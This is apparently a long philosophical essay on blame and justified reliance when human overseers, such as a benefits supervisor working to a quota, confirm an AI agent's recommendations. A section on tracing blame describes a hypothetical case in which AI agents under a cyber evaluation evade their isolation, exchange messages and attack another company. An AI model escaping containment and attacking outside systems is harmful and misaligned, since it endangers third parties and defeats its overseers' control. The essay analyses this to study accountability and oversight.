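Suppose the supervisor skipped the training because she thought it would repeat last year's, and did not think she was doing anything wrong. Perhaps she should have read the agenda, but it came in a long email and she believed she had taken in the important part. An investigator could trace her decisions back through years of work without finding a moment when she thought "I ought to do this, and I am not going to". Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement in this way akrasia. Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame less often than others suppose. Rosen thinks that one can hardly ever be confident in blaming anybody, because it is so hard to tell whether a person acted against her judgement or talked herself into thinking the act was fine.

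In a 2008 reply to Rosen, William FitzPatrick rejects the idea that the chain has to end in an act the person knew was wrong. He holds that a person is to blame for her ignorance if others could reasonably have expected her to avoid or correct it, given her abilities and opportunities, and she failed to because of a vice such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. People can exercise these vices without noticing. A supervisor who dismisses a colleague's warning about lump sums because she thinks he is fussy may feel that she is being sensible. FitzPatrick could still blame her for what she then fails to learn, and that seems right.

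George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), goes further and denies that responsibility depends on awareness. In one of his cases, a woman leaves the family dog in a hot car while she picks up her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there and forgets the dog. Sher holds her responsible because she had the information she needed, fell short of a standard that applied to her, and did so because of the attitudes and dispositions that make her the person she is. Critics find it unfair to blame someone for a lapse she could not have noticed at the time.

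Both replies suit overseers better than the regress argument does, because an overseer's job is to notice things and her role sets a standard to judge her by. But they also give her excuses that an angry family might overlook. FitzPatrick's test depends partly on her opportunities, which the office controls. On Sher's account, she is to blame only if the lapse comes from something about her. If any competent person would miss a payslip after four hours at 96 seconds a file, the lapse comes from the schedule, so Sher's account gives no reason to blame her.

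### Approving what one knows one has not checked

Unlike Smith's doctor, the supervisor suspects that she is missing something. She knows that she has not read the file and that some of the agent's recommendations are wrong, but not that this is one of them. A driver who crosses a junction with her eyes shut also doesn't know whether a car is coming, but nobody would accept her ignorance as an excuse, because she knew that she could not see.

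It is therefore more accurate to say that the supervisor took a risk with the family's income than that she acted in ignorance. Calling it a risk does not settle whether she did wrong, since risks can be justified, perhaps because the system errs less often than people do. But she can no longer defend herself just by saying, truthfully, that she did not know the family qualified. She also needs to explain why it was reasonable to confirm a file she had not read.

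Whether she believed the risk was too high also affects the regress. If she did and confirmed anyway because she wanted to go home, the chain ends at her click, and even Rosen and Zimmerman would blame her. Criminal lawyers use the word recklessness for knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Most people in her job probably assume instead that somebody worked out a safe pace before setting the quota. A supervisor who thinks so knows about the risk but does not know that taking it is wrong. On Rosen and Zimmerman's argument, she is excused unless her trust in the quota goes back to something she knew was wrong. FitzPatrick would ask whether she had a fair chance to find out how the office set the quota.

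She can also be mistaken about the size of the risk. Suppose she thinks one stop in a thousand is wrong, when the true figure is one in twenty. She has no time to check every file, but she can ask for the error rate in one email, and the answer is relevant to every file she reviews. An overseer who has never asked how often the system is wrong therefore has a much weaker excuse than one who has not read a particular file. If she asks and the office replies that nobody has measured it, the office can no longer say the question never came up, and she has to decide whether to keep confirming stops without knowing the risk.

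### Putting a number on blame

Risks come in sizes, and so may blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a formula for degrees of blame. They compare what a person did with something else she could have done, and ask how much less likely the alternative would have made the harm and how much more it would have cost her. Cost includes time, effort, distress and danger. For each alternative,

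degree of blame = (chance of harm given what she did − chance of harm given the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The first bracket counts as zero if the alternative would have made the harm more likely, and the extra cost counts as zero if the alternative would have cost less. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less an alternative's extra cost reduces the blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the choice of N depends on the situation and is somewhat subjective. A person's overall degree of blame is the highest figure across all the alternatives.

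Suppose that if a supervisor confirms a stop without reading it, there is a 5 per cent chance that the stop is wrongful, and that a full check would reduce this to 1 per cent. The check has a cost of 30 more than a quick click, and N is 100. Her degree of blame for skipping the check is 0.04 × (1 − 30/100) = 0.028. She could also have glanced at the payslip alone, at an extra cost of 10, which would have reduced the chance to 1.5 per cent. Her degree of blame for skipping the glance is 0.035 × (1 − 10/100) = 0.0315. Her overall degree of blame is the higher figure, 0.0315. She is more to blame for skipping the glance than the full check because the glance was so easy.

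The result depends heavily on whose probabilities go into the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the person's own. They describe a doctor who honestly thinks a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read them. In the developer's tests, the agent misread 12 per cent of payslips with lump sums. If the supervisor ought to have known that this file contained one, and if every misreading leads to a stop, her figure for omitting the full check rises to 0.11 × 0.7 = 0.077. If her screen had shown the agent's confidence score, and a score that low meant a mistake four times in ten, the figure would be 0.39 × 0.7 = 0.273, almost ten times the original. She makes the same click each time, so the formula shows how much depends on what she should have known,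 but somebody has to settle that before using it.

The manager set the pace of 96 seconds a file. Suppose that 100 of the day's 300 recommendations are stops, that their errors are independent and that the supervisor confirms them all without reading them. The chance that at least one family wrongly loses its payment that day is 99.4 per cent. If the manager had paid for enough staff to check every stop in full, the chance would have been 63.4 per cent. If the staff cost him 60 on the same scale, his degree of blame for that outcome is 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144. The supervisor's is close to zero, because checking one more file would hardly have changed the chance that at least one family wrongly lost its payment.

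The order reverses for the loss to this one family, where the manager's figure is 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 and the supervisor's is 0.028. The formula weighs the whole cost of extra staff against the benefit to one family, although the same staff would have protected a hundred. An office that investigates complaints one at a time will therefore tend to find fault with the person who clicked, and only someone who looks at the whole day will see the manager's share.

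*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a related problem, in which a hundred fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and so does the same. Since none of them could have changed much alone, the original formula gives each a degree of blame close to zero, although together they emptied the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern instead calculate the group's blame, based on what its members could have achieved by coordinating and how hard that would have been. The group is hardly to blame if no two fishermen speak the same language, but very much to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, then divides the group's blame among its members. Supervisors who each think it pointless to complain about the quota are in a similar position,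 and their blame depends on how hard it would have been to complain together.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to how the original approach treats people who are certain that the harm will happen anyway. If each member of a ten-person firing squad knows that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots, none of them changes the probability of the death, so the original approach holds none of them responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. On his definition, a person who caused a harm is responsible for it if she believed that an alternative would have made the harm less likely, or that it would have left the harm equally likely but made her less likely to cause it. He takes responsibility to be weaker than blame, and his definition leaves costs aside.

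Suppose that whenever the supervisor overrides a stop, her manager reinstates it. She then cannot improve the family's chances, and if she knows this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives her zero degree of blame. On Beckers's definition, she can still be responsible for confirming the stop, because she could have let the manager cause the loss instead. That seems right for the firing squad but less obviously right for an overseer. She could also avoid causing losses herself by passing difficult files to a colleague who confirms everything, but the families would be no better off.

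### From missing blame to missing control

Several philosophers have concluded that the idea of a single gap in blame needs revising. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the gap into four, which correspond closely to blameworthiness, answerability, accountability and prospective responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the benefits office |
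|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can legitimately blame | The supervisor, the office and the developer each have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her reasons to others | The supervisor cannot tell the family why the agent recommended a stop |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to a public forum | The office cannot explain the decision to an auditor, because the expertise is at a private company |
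| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | An engineer files the test report and does not think about who might need it |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had gaps in culpability long before learning machines, because many people each contribute a little to a bad result. AI adds opacity to this problem. They worry that people who can expect a valid excuse will take less care, that victims will find it harder to get compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat.

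Fixing one of the four gaps can cause problems with another. If the office adds the agent's confidence score to the supervisor's screen but leaves her quota at 300, she can explain her decisions a little better. But she also loses her best excuse, ignorance, without gaining any time to act on what she now knows.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that there are gaps in blame. A responsibility gap would exist if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human could be blamed for it. They argue that this is incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and if there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it. So fitting blame can always be attributed to someone. The weak point is the claim that we can only have a reason to do what is possible, because a bankrupt woman seems to have a reason to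 repay her friends even though she cannot.

Their explanation of why people believe in gaps does not depend on that claim. A person who sees a terrible result may assume that somebody must be to blame, even though it was an accident and everyone has a good excuse. Or she may look only at the people closest to the harm. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a factory where a machine injures a worker because the safety officers and facility managers failed to put certain safety measures in place. The staff running the machines have an excuse, since those measures were not their job, and the blame goes to the people who set up the conditions for the work. In the benefits office, these would be the manager who set the quota and the engineers who tested the agent. A company that sets up an AI system so that nobody will be blamed is itself to blame for doing so.

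They also reject Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. They say that if the machine cannot respond to moral reasons, it is more like a small child, and that people do not see a gap in responsibility when a small child does damage.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, where an agent has less control than the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine, imitate. Such an agent poses a morally unacceptable risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he hits no one, while a careful driver who causes an accident because the sun dazzled her does not. The people who build, regulate and deploy a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. An inspector could therefore criticise the benefits office for getting one stop in twenty wrong, before any family had complained and without deciding who was to blame. But he would need a view on what error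 rate is acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give no figure, suggesting only that it may be lower for machines than for people.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the old concept of a responsibility gap with two others, and keeps the word "gap" for a different problem. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. The family has one if the developer's test report is in a folder that nobody outside the company knows about. A control misalignment means control is in the wrong place, as when the supervisor has the override button but only her manager can give her the time to use it well. An investigator with access to the files may be able to close the epistemic gap, but the misalignment will remain until somebody reorganises the work.

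### Tracing blame when agents break out of a test

Tracing blame to earlier decisions is harder when the people who made them work in different places and no overseer approved the harmful act. Suppose an AI laboratory tests the cyber skills of a large group of agents that it believes it has isolated from the internet and from one another.

The agents find a way to exchange messages, and over a weekend some of them attack another company's computers. The company notices the attack on Monday but cannot tell who is behind it. The laboratory connects the attack to its own agents a week later, when its investigators read the messages.

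During that week, the company knows about the attack, while the laboratory knows about the evaluation. The agents' messages contain information about the attack from the start. This system-held information is unusually accessible because anyone at the laboratory with access to the messages could have read them, whereas nobody can read a plan off billions of weights. The opacity of neural networks is therefore a poor explanation for what people do not know that week. A better explanation would cover what the laboratory was monitoring and who would have received an alert.

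An engineer on duty that weekend might have an excellent excuse, since hardly anyone would have predicted an attack on that particular company. It is much harder to say that nobody could have foreseen harm of this kind. Evaluators isolate agents with cyber skills because the agents might otherwise reach systems outside the test, so the isolation is evidence that somebody had thought of the danger. The laboratory would have to defend its confidence that the isolation was working.

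Whether that confidence was reasonable depends on what happened before the weekend. If engineers had tested the isolation thoroughly and it had held, they may have made an honest mistake about a risk they had taken seriously. If nobody had tested it because everyone assumed someone else had, FitzPatrick's account would support blaming them even though none of them knowingly did wrong, while Rosen and Zimmerman's would not. If someone had seen signs of the messages and let the evaluation run, that person would be to blame for doing so and for what colleagues failed to find out as a result. In each case, the decision that matters was made before the attack, probably by people who were not watching the agents when it began.

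This kind of excuse is also temporary. Once the laboratory has published what happened, any other laboratory that runs such an evaluation has reason to check whether its agents are as isolated as it believes.

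## When an overseer is justified in relying on a system she cannot check

The supervisor confirmed the family's stop without opening the file, and she still has to explain why that was reasonable. Her best answer may be that the agent is usually right, and more often than she would be. People rely on doctors, mechanics and fuel gauges for much the same reason, and few would call them irresponsible.

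### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of them, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reason to believe it. If a garage attendant checks a motorist's oil and tells her it is fine, she may believe him without looking. She is epistemically dependent on him, and she would depend far more on a cardiologist, whose tests she could not perform, assess or perhaps even understand.

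The motorist's reasons are odd in that they concern the attendant and not the oil. If the attendant only took a colleague's word for it, and the colleague took someone else's, the chain has to end with a person who looked at the dipstick. Long chains are normal in science. Hardwig describes a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

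He concludes that where there are experts, a rational layperson should usually not make up her own mind. She can raise objections, but she has to let the experts judge them. If she insisted on thinking everything through for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. But she may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, biased or protecting colleagues. If the experts disagree, she may have to suspend judgement. If she cannot find out who the experts are, she cannot rationally defer to anyone.

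In the benefits office, the supervisor takes her manager's word that the agent is accurate, and the manager takes the developer's. The chain ends with the developer's engineers, whose test results are evidence that the agent usually reads files correctly, but none of them looked at this family's payslip. The agent processed it, but it is doubtful whether an agent has reasons in Hardwig's sense, since he ties expertise to sustained inquiry into a subject. The supervisor may not need to settle that. Drivers trust a fuel gauge, which has no reasons, because it has been right before. The office should be warier of the developer, which has an interest in quoting a high accuracy figure because it wants its contract renewed.

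### Epistemic enslavement

In 1998, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued that dependence on a computer system can go so far that the user is no longer responsible for what she does with it. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets out his argument and criticises it. He calls a user epistemically enslaved if she depends on an expert system and works in an "epistemic niche", which has four conditions:

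- **Inscrutability.** She cannot monitor what the computers are doing, or cannot keep track of it all.
- **Pressure.** She has to make some decisions in very little time, without extra expertise from outside.
- **Error.** The system may contain bugs, a faulty model of the world or other defects that testing cannot rule out.
- **Opacity.** Because of the other three conditions, she cannot question the system as people question a human expert to find out whether he is reliable.

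The supervisor comes close to meeting all four. Her screen does link to the file, which gives her a way to check the agent, but she rarely has time to use it. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. An enslaved user does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts from the system, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
2. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others.
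3. Deciding for oneself and accounting for one's actions are part of moral autonomy, so she lacks that too.
4. A person without moral autonomy is not morally responsible for the disasters that result from her use of the system.
5. Therefore, the enslaved user is not morally responsible for them, even if she helped to cause them.

The abstract of van den Hoven's *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes users whose "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". That fits the supervisor well, because the agent lets her decide 300 claims a day when she could read only 80 files, but she can give her own reasons for very few of those decisions. Van den Hoven still gives such users a "meta-task responsibility" to see that they can do their work without causing harm.

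Rooksby replies that enslavement in this sense is extremely common. By that standard, she would be enslaved to her mechanic, to the makers of her power tools and to her own glasses. The conditions other than pressure apply to much ordinary reliance on experts, and plenty of people work under pressure. If van den Hoven were right, people would be responsible for far less than anyone supposes. She adds that it matters little that the expert is a machine, because ordinary equipment can also fail without its designer or builder being at fault.

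This reply makes the conclusion look hard to accept but doesn't show which premise is false. Depending on an expert sometimes does excuse people. A driver whose brakes fail the day after a competent mechanic serviced them is not to blame for the crash, but she would be if she had heard them grinding and driven on. She depends on the mechanic to the same degree in both cases, so the difference in blame comes from whether it was reasonable to keep trusting him.

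Rooksby also disputes particular steps in van den Hoven's argument, including the claim that a user in a niche has no choice but to believe the system. Van den Hoven reasoned that people cannot simply choose their beliefs and that the user's training has taught her that the system's information is accurate. Rooksby answers with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise in one's reasoning. An air traffic controller who has seen a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear may still believe that the runway is occupied, yet accept that it is clear because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. Such a user can defend her deference as rational, but she cannot claim that she had no choice.

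The example also shows how hard it can be to establish that defence. The computer may be right about runways more often than the controller in general, but she has just seen the plane. Rooksby does not settle when a person in this position should trust her own judgement.

A user who cannot help believing the system may still have a choice about what to do. Van den Hoven discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver because a computer wrongly listed his car as stolen. Rooksby grants, for the sake of argument, that they could not have known about the mistake. But the computer listing was only information about the car, not an instruction to shoot. If the officers had less deadly options, they could have avoided the death despite their ignorance, and they are answerable for it. She treats blame as a separate question. She accepts that a user with no reasonable alternative to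 following the system's instruction may not be responsible at all.

The supervisor had less discretion than the officers because the agent recommended an action and her screen had only two buttons. A third button could have sent the family a letter asking about the payment before the stop took effect, but the people who designed her screen did not include one. If she had had that button and ignored it, she would be in much the same position as the officers.

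### When deferring leads to fewer mistakes

Suppose the agent is right on 95 per cent of the day's 300 files and the supervisor, after a quick look, would be right on 85 per cent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, that neither's accuracy depends on whether the family qualifies, and that half the payments should stop.

The day ends with 15 errors if she always defers to the agent and 45 if she always follows her own view. They disagree on about 55 files, and the agent is right on about 43 of those (77 per cent) while she is right on about 13. On average they are both wrong on two more, which neither policy would catch.

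If all errors were equally bad, she should therefore never override the agent on her quick judgement alone. But a wrongful stop leaves a family without money for food, while a wrongful continuation costs the office a payment it may be able to recover. When the agent recommends a stop and she disagrees, the stop is right in about 77 cases out of 100 and wrong in 23. Overriding is better only if a wrongful stop is more than 77/23, or about 3.4, times as bad as a wrongful continuation.

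Suppose a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a wrongful continuation. The supervisor should then override every stop she disagrees with and accept every recommendation to continue. The expected number of wrongful stops falls from 7.5 to about 1, while wrongful continuations rise from 7.5 to about 29. She now makes 30 errors instead of 15, and most of her overrides are mistakes, but the total harm, measured in wrongful continuations, falls from 45 to 34.5. A manager who counted only errors would therefore be wrong to tell her to stop overriding.

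The result also depends on how much her errors overlap with the agent's. In the table below, her accuracy and the agent's are unchanged, and the overlap is the same for families that qualify and those that do not.

| How the errors overlap | Files both get wrong | Files they disagree on | Agent right when they disagree | How many times as bad a wrongful stop must be for overriding to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
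| They never err on the same file | 0 | 60 | 75% | 3 |
| Errors are independent | 2.25 | 55.5 | 77% | 3.4 |
| Errors tend to coincide | 9 | 42 | 86% | 6 |
| She errs on every file the agent gets wrong | 15 | 30 | 100% | Overriding never pays |

The supervisor and the agent are likely to make the same errors if she forms her view from the agent's one-line reason, or if the same confusing payslips mislead them both. Her agreement and disagreement are then weaker evidence of whether the agent is right. If their errors are independent, fewer than 1 per cent of the files she and the agent agree on are wrong, but if they share nine errors, 3.5 per cent are. An office that wants a second opinion from its supervisor should let her see the file before the recommendation, though that would be hard to do well at 96 seconds a file.

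The calculation changes if the supervisor has evidence that the agent lacks. When the agent recommends a stop, the odds are 19 to 1 that the stop is right. If she disagrees, the odds fall to about 3.4 to 1, because she is between five and six times as likely to think that a family qualifies when it does as when it does not. Now suppose that, after the agent has processed the file, a letter from the father's employer confirms that the payment was back pay. If such a letter is 100 times as likely when the family qualifies as when it does not, the letter alone makes the odds 100 to 19 that the stop is wrong. A supervisor who still deferred because the agent is right more often than she is would make the mistake that the air traffic controller risks.

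### A reasonable policy and an unjustified stop

Suppose that nothing in the office's records casts doubt on the agent, the costs favour deferring to it, and the supervisor confirms the stop. She may be justified in relying on the agent, but it does not follow that anyone can justify stopping this family's payment. If the family asks for a reason and she replies that the agent is right 95 per cent of the time, she tells them nothing about their own income. She could give the same reply to every family whose payment she stopped that day, including the seven or eight that still qualify.

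*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes van den Hoven's definition of epistemic dependence, which describes this difficulty. A user depends on a system if she can explain what she did and why only in terms of the system, and she may have no "system independent reasons" to offer. The paper also describes a man who walks to the fridge for the milk he bought yesterday, not knowing that someone has stolen it. He acts rationally and is blameless, though he is wrong about the milk. Likewise, the supervisor could be reasonable to trust the agent even if the family's income was never above the limit.

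Hardwig requires the chain to end with someone who has the evidence. The supervisor need not have read the payslip herself, provided that someone at the office can read it when the family asks and say how much the father earns and why it is too much. If nobody can do that, the office has a reasonable policy for handling claims but no justification for this stop. In the family's case, someone who opened the payslip would find no justification, because the stop was wrong. What explanation the people affected can demand is a separate question.

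### Trust based on a track record

Some philosophers think that a system's reliability can justify belief in its results without anyone following how it produced them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend this view for computer simulations and suggest that much of it applies to other uses of computers. They accept that most scientific computing is opaque to humans in Humphreys's strong sense, which they explain as a person's inability to access every step or to survey the steps (check them all in the time she has). They compare this to mathematics, where nobody can examine every natural number, so mathematicians prove claims about all of them by methods such as induction and then have to explain why those methods are sound.

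Durán and Formanek's answer for computers, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. The benefits office could draw on all four. It could have experienced staff carefully decide a sample of claims and compare their decisions with the agent's. It could change details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents, and check whether the recommendation changes. It could also keep a record of the agent's errors and ask people who know benefits law to examine how the developer built and tested the agent.

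A later account, *Beyond transparency* (2025), states that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. It contrasts this reliabilist principle with the view that justification comes from access to the algorithm's inner workings, using the example of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals. On the transparency view, someone who could see how the algorithm worked would be justified in believing its verdicts. A reliabilist would first ask whether the verdicts tend to be true, and would reject them if they do not. This seems a strong point in reliabilism's favour, because a person can fully understand an unreliable method.

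But the simple principle is too lenient for an overseer. If only the agent's actual reliability matters, an overseer who has never asked about its error rate is as justified in believing its output as one who has studied an audit. That may be acceptable as a theory of belief, but it is a poor standard for someone whose job is to catch errors. She needs some reason to think the agent is reliable, which is closer to what Hardwig requires.

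She also needs to know which kinds of cases the agent is reliable on. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines a person deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. A classifier with a high reported success rate labels it as probably a dog. She does not know that every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and that it recognises wolves by the snow. The reported success rate is accurate only for pictures like those. Babushkina argues that deciding responsibly with such a system requires evaluating one's reasons for believing its output. The agent's 95 per cent has the same weakness, since the agent misread 12 per cent of payslips with lump sums in the developer's tests.

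A record of past uses can also reveal some errors and miss others. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that hiring managers never see the good candidates whom a system wrongly rejected. The benefits office has the opposite problem, because families complain about wrongful stops but nobody complains about a payment that should have ended. Even among the stops, a family that gives up without appealing looks the same in the record as a family that no longer qualified. To know how often the agent is right, the office has to check a random sample of cases, including undisputed ones.

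In a 2021 paper, Durán and Karin Jongsma applied reliabilism to medical AI and argued that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in trusting its result but doesn't settle what she should do about it. The deference calculation supports them, since the supervisor can accept that a stop is probably right and still have good reason not to make it.

### Evidence that could show the output is wrong

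Buijsman and Veluwenkamp begin with individual outputs, where the track-record defence is weakest. Knowing that a system is reliable overall gives a user little help in telling which of its outputs are wrong. They call her epistemically dependent to the extent that she has difficulty verifying the outputs independently. Understanding the system does not always help. If an algorithm decides by flipping a coin, she can understand it completely and still have no idea whether its answer is correct.

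They propose that designers give users defeaters, meaning information that weakens the case for an output. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the system is reliable in this case, but is not itself evidence for the opposite answer. For the supervisor, the employer's letter would be a rebutting defeater, and a low confidence score would be an undercutting one.

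Either kind of defeater could have helped the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship's system first correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but then returned a military identification because an operator had not reset its range and it had picked up a different aircraft on the ground. A warning about the range would have been an undercutting defeater, but the crew had no such warning. They did have rebutting defeaters. A log of commercial flights listed the airliner, but the crew member who checked it missed the entry, partly because he was confused about time zones. Another screen, far from the one the crew were using to track the flight, showed that the plane was climbing, when an attacker would have been descending. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think the operators are to blame because this information was readily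 available. That seems harsh on people who had minutes to decide and had to look for it on another screen.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could not inspect his early-warning system's calculation, but he had other grounds for judging its output. On 26 September 1983, the system indicated with the highest certainty that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reported a malfunction, partly because he distrusted the system and partly because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a consideration the system did not take into account. It had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch.

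From 2013, the Dutch tax agency used an algorithm that marked some applications for benefits as potentially fraudulent, and it wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, an official had to decide whether to investigate each applicant, but the system showed her only whether the application was suspicious. The managers had deliberately given officials as little information as possible. An official could look through an applicant's details once she had decided to investigate, but this took a long time, and small mistakes in the application could lead to penalties. The affair played an important part in the Dutch cabinet's resignation in 2021.

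Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest several defeaters that the agency could have shown. The original fraud involved people who registered at false addresses, so an applicant who had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years was probably honest. The system could also have tested whether changing the applicant's nationality would change its verdict, and warned the official if so. They add that a user must avoid counting evidence twice. If the algorithm has already taken the address into account and still flags the application as suspicious, the address is a much weaker reason to overrule it.

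Such information can change when the supervisor should override the agent. With no warning, she should override on her own judgement only if a wrongful stop is at least 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful continuation. If the developer had sent its test report, she would have known that the agent is right on only 88 per cent of files with lump sums, assuming that every misreading leads to a wrong recommendation. A ratio of 1.3 would then have been enough. If a low confidence score means a mistake four times in ten, as before, the stop is wrong in 79 per cent of the cases where she sees that score and disagrees, so she should override even if the two mistakes are equally bad. Neither warning mentions the family's income, but both help her decide by telling her how far to trust the agent.

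Defeaters take time to read, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp concede that users may combine them badly and make worse decisions. They don't specify how strong a defeater must be before the system shows it. The benefits office could reasonably show a warning only when it could change the decision. If both mistakes are equally bad, that would be when the warning indicates that the agent's accuracy is below the supervisor's 85 per cent. If wrongful stops are worse, the office should show warnings before accuracy falls that far. But a warning on every file would be useless to a supervisor with 96 seconds for each.

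### Overseers who can no longer keep score

These calculations all assume that somebody knows how often the agent is right. In the benefits office, finding out is slow but not difficult, since a clerk can read the file and apply the income limit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a much more extreme case, a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. It argues that theories of legitimate authority assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has had to examine this assumption because it has always been true.

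Joseph Raz's theory comes closest to the track-record defence. He holds that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. They need not understand its reasoning, but Rost notes that they must be able to assess its performance. Similarly, a parliament can delegate decisions to a central bank because it can monitor the bank and take the powers back. Monitoring may fail if an AI understands the parliament much better than the parliament understands the AI. Rost tests the imagined AI against six requirements, including accountability and openness to correction, and finds structural failures in four. One safeguard can ordinarily make up for another, but when the difference in ability is extreme, they begin to fail together because each depends on the same human capacity for oversight.

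The argument may require more comparability than oversight needs. A farmer who knows no meteorology can judge a weather forecaster by writing down each forecast and checking it against the next day's weather. She only needs to recognise whether it rained, and for many tasks recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one. Keeping such a record becomes impossible only when people cannot recognise success, or recognise it too late. Suppose a government asks an AI system which of two benefit reforms will leave fewer children poor in 30 years. Nobody can check the system's answers to such questions before the government has to choose, and a good record of predicting next month's benefit claims may be very weak evidence that the system can predict poverty 30 years ahead.

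An overseer of that decision has no 95 per cent figure to use in the calculation. She also has no good estimate of her own accuracy, so she cannot justify trusting herself instead. She might ask a second AI system to assess the first, much as a patient asks his doctor about a cardiologist. Hardwig observes that this extends a person's reliance on experts without ending it. If the two systems learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

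Even a perfect record would not settle who should decide. Rost cites the political philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone has the right to be in charge from the fact that he knows more. A government could be justified in believing the system's forecast about child poverty, but voters could still object that nobody had asked them how much they were willing to pay to reduce that poverty.

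## What overseers catch and how they are blamed

The benefits supervisor needs more than an override button to catch the agent's mistakes.

### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | In the benefits office |
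|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The override button works, unless her manager reinstates the stops she overrides |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | A one-line reason rarely tells her which stop is wrong |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head | Her attention drifts after 200 similar files |
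| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight | She cares about wrongful stops as well as her quota |

Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to do the job. Causal power requires a real option, not what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that isn't connected to anything.

They argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A well-meaning but ineffective overseer is therefore not morally responsible for reducing the risk. This excuses her too easily if we apply the conditions only to the moment she acts. In Holly Smith's example, a well-meaning doctor gave a baby too much oxygen. He lacked epistemic access at the time because he had not read his medical journal. To blame him, we have to apply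 the conditions again to the evening when he could have read it.

The conditions are more useful for working out why oversight failed. An overseer who cannot see a mistake needs better information or more time, but neither will help one who sees it and has a reason to let it through.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. The supervisor made an error of commission when she confirmed the family's stop.

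Not every such error is due to the system, since she might have misread the payslip on her own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-assisted pathology, describes a measure that avoids this problem by counting only cases in which a person first judges correctly and then accepts a wrong output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The two samples switched to a wrong recommendation at rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent.

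Those figures may be too optimistic for the benefits office, where the supervisor sees the recommendation first and often sees little else. The participants answered before they saw the advice. Sterz and colleagues recommend this order because people who see the output first tend to notice the evidence that fits it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In the benefits office, overriding takes one click, just like confirming, but deciding which to do can take six minutes.

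It is less clear that giving people more time reduces automation bias. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, studies have found conflicting effects of time pressure, and the effect may depend on the task.

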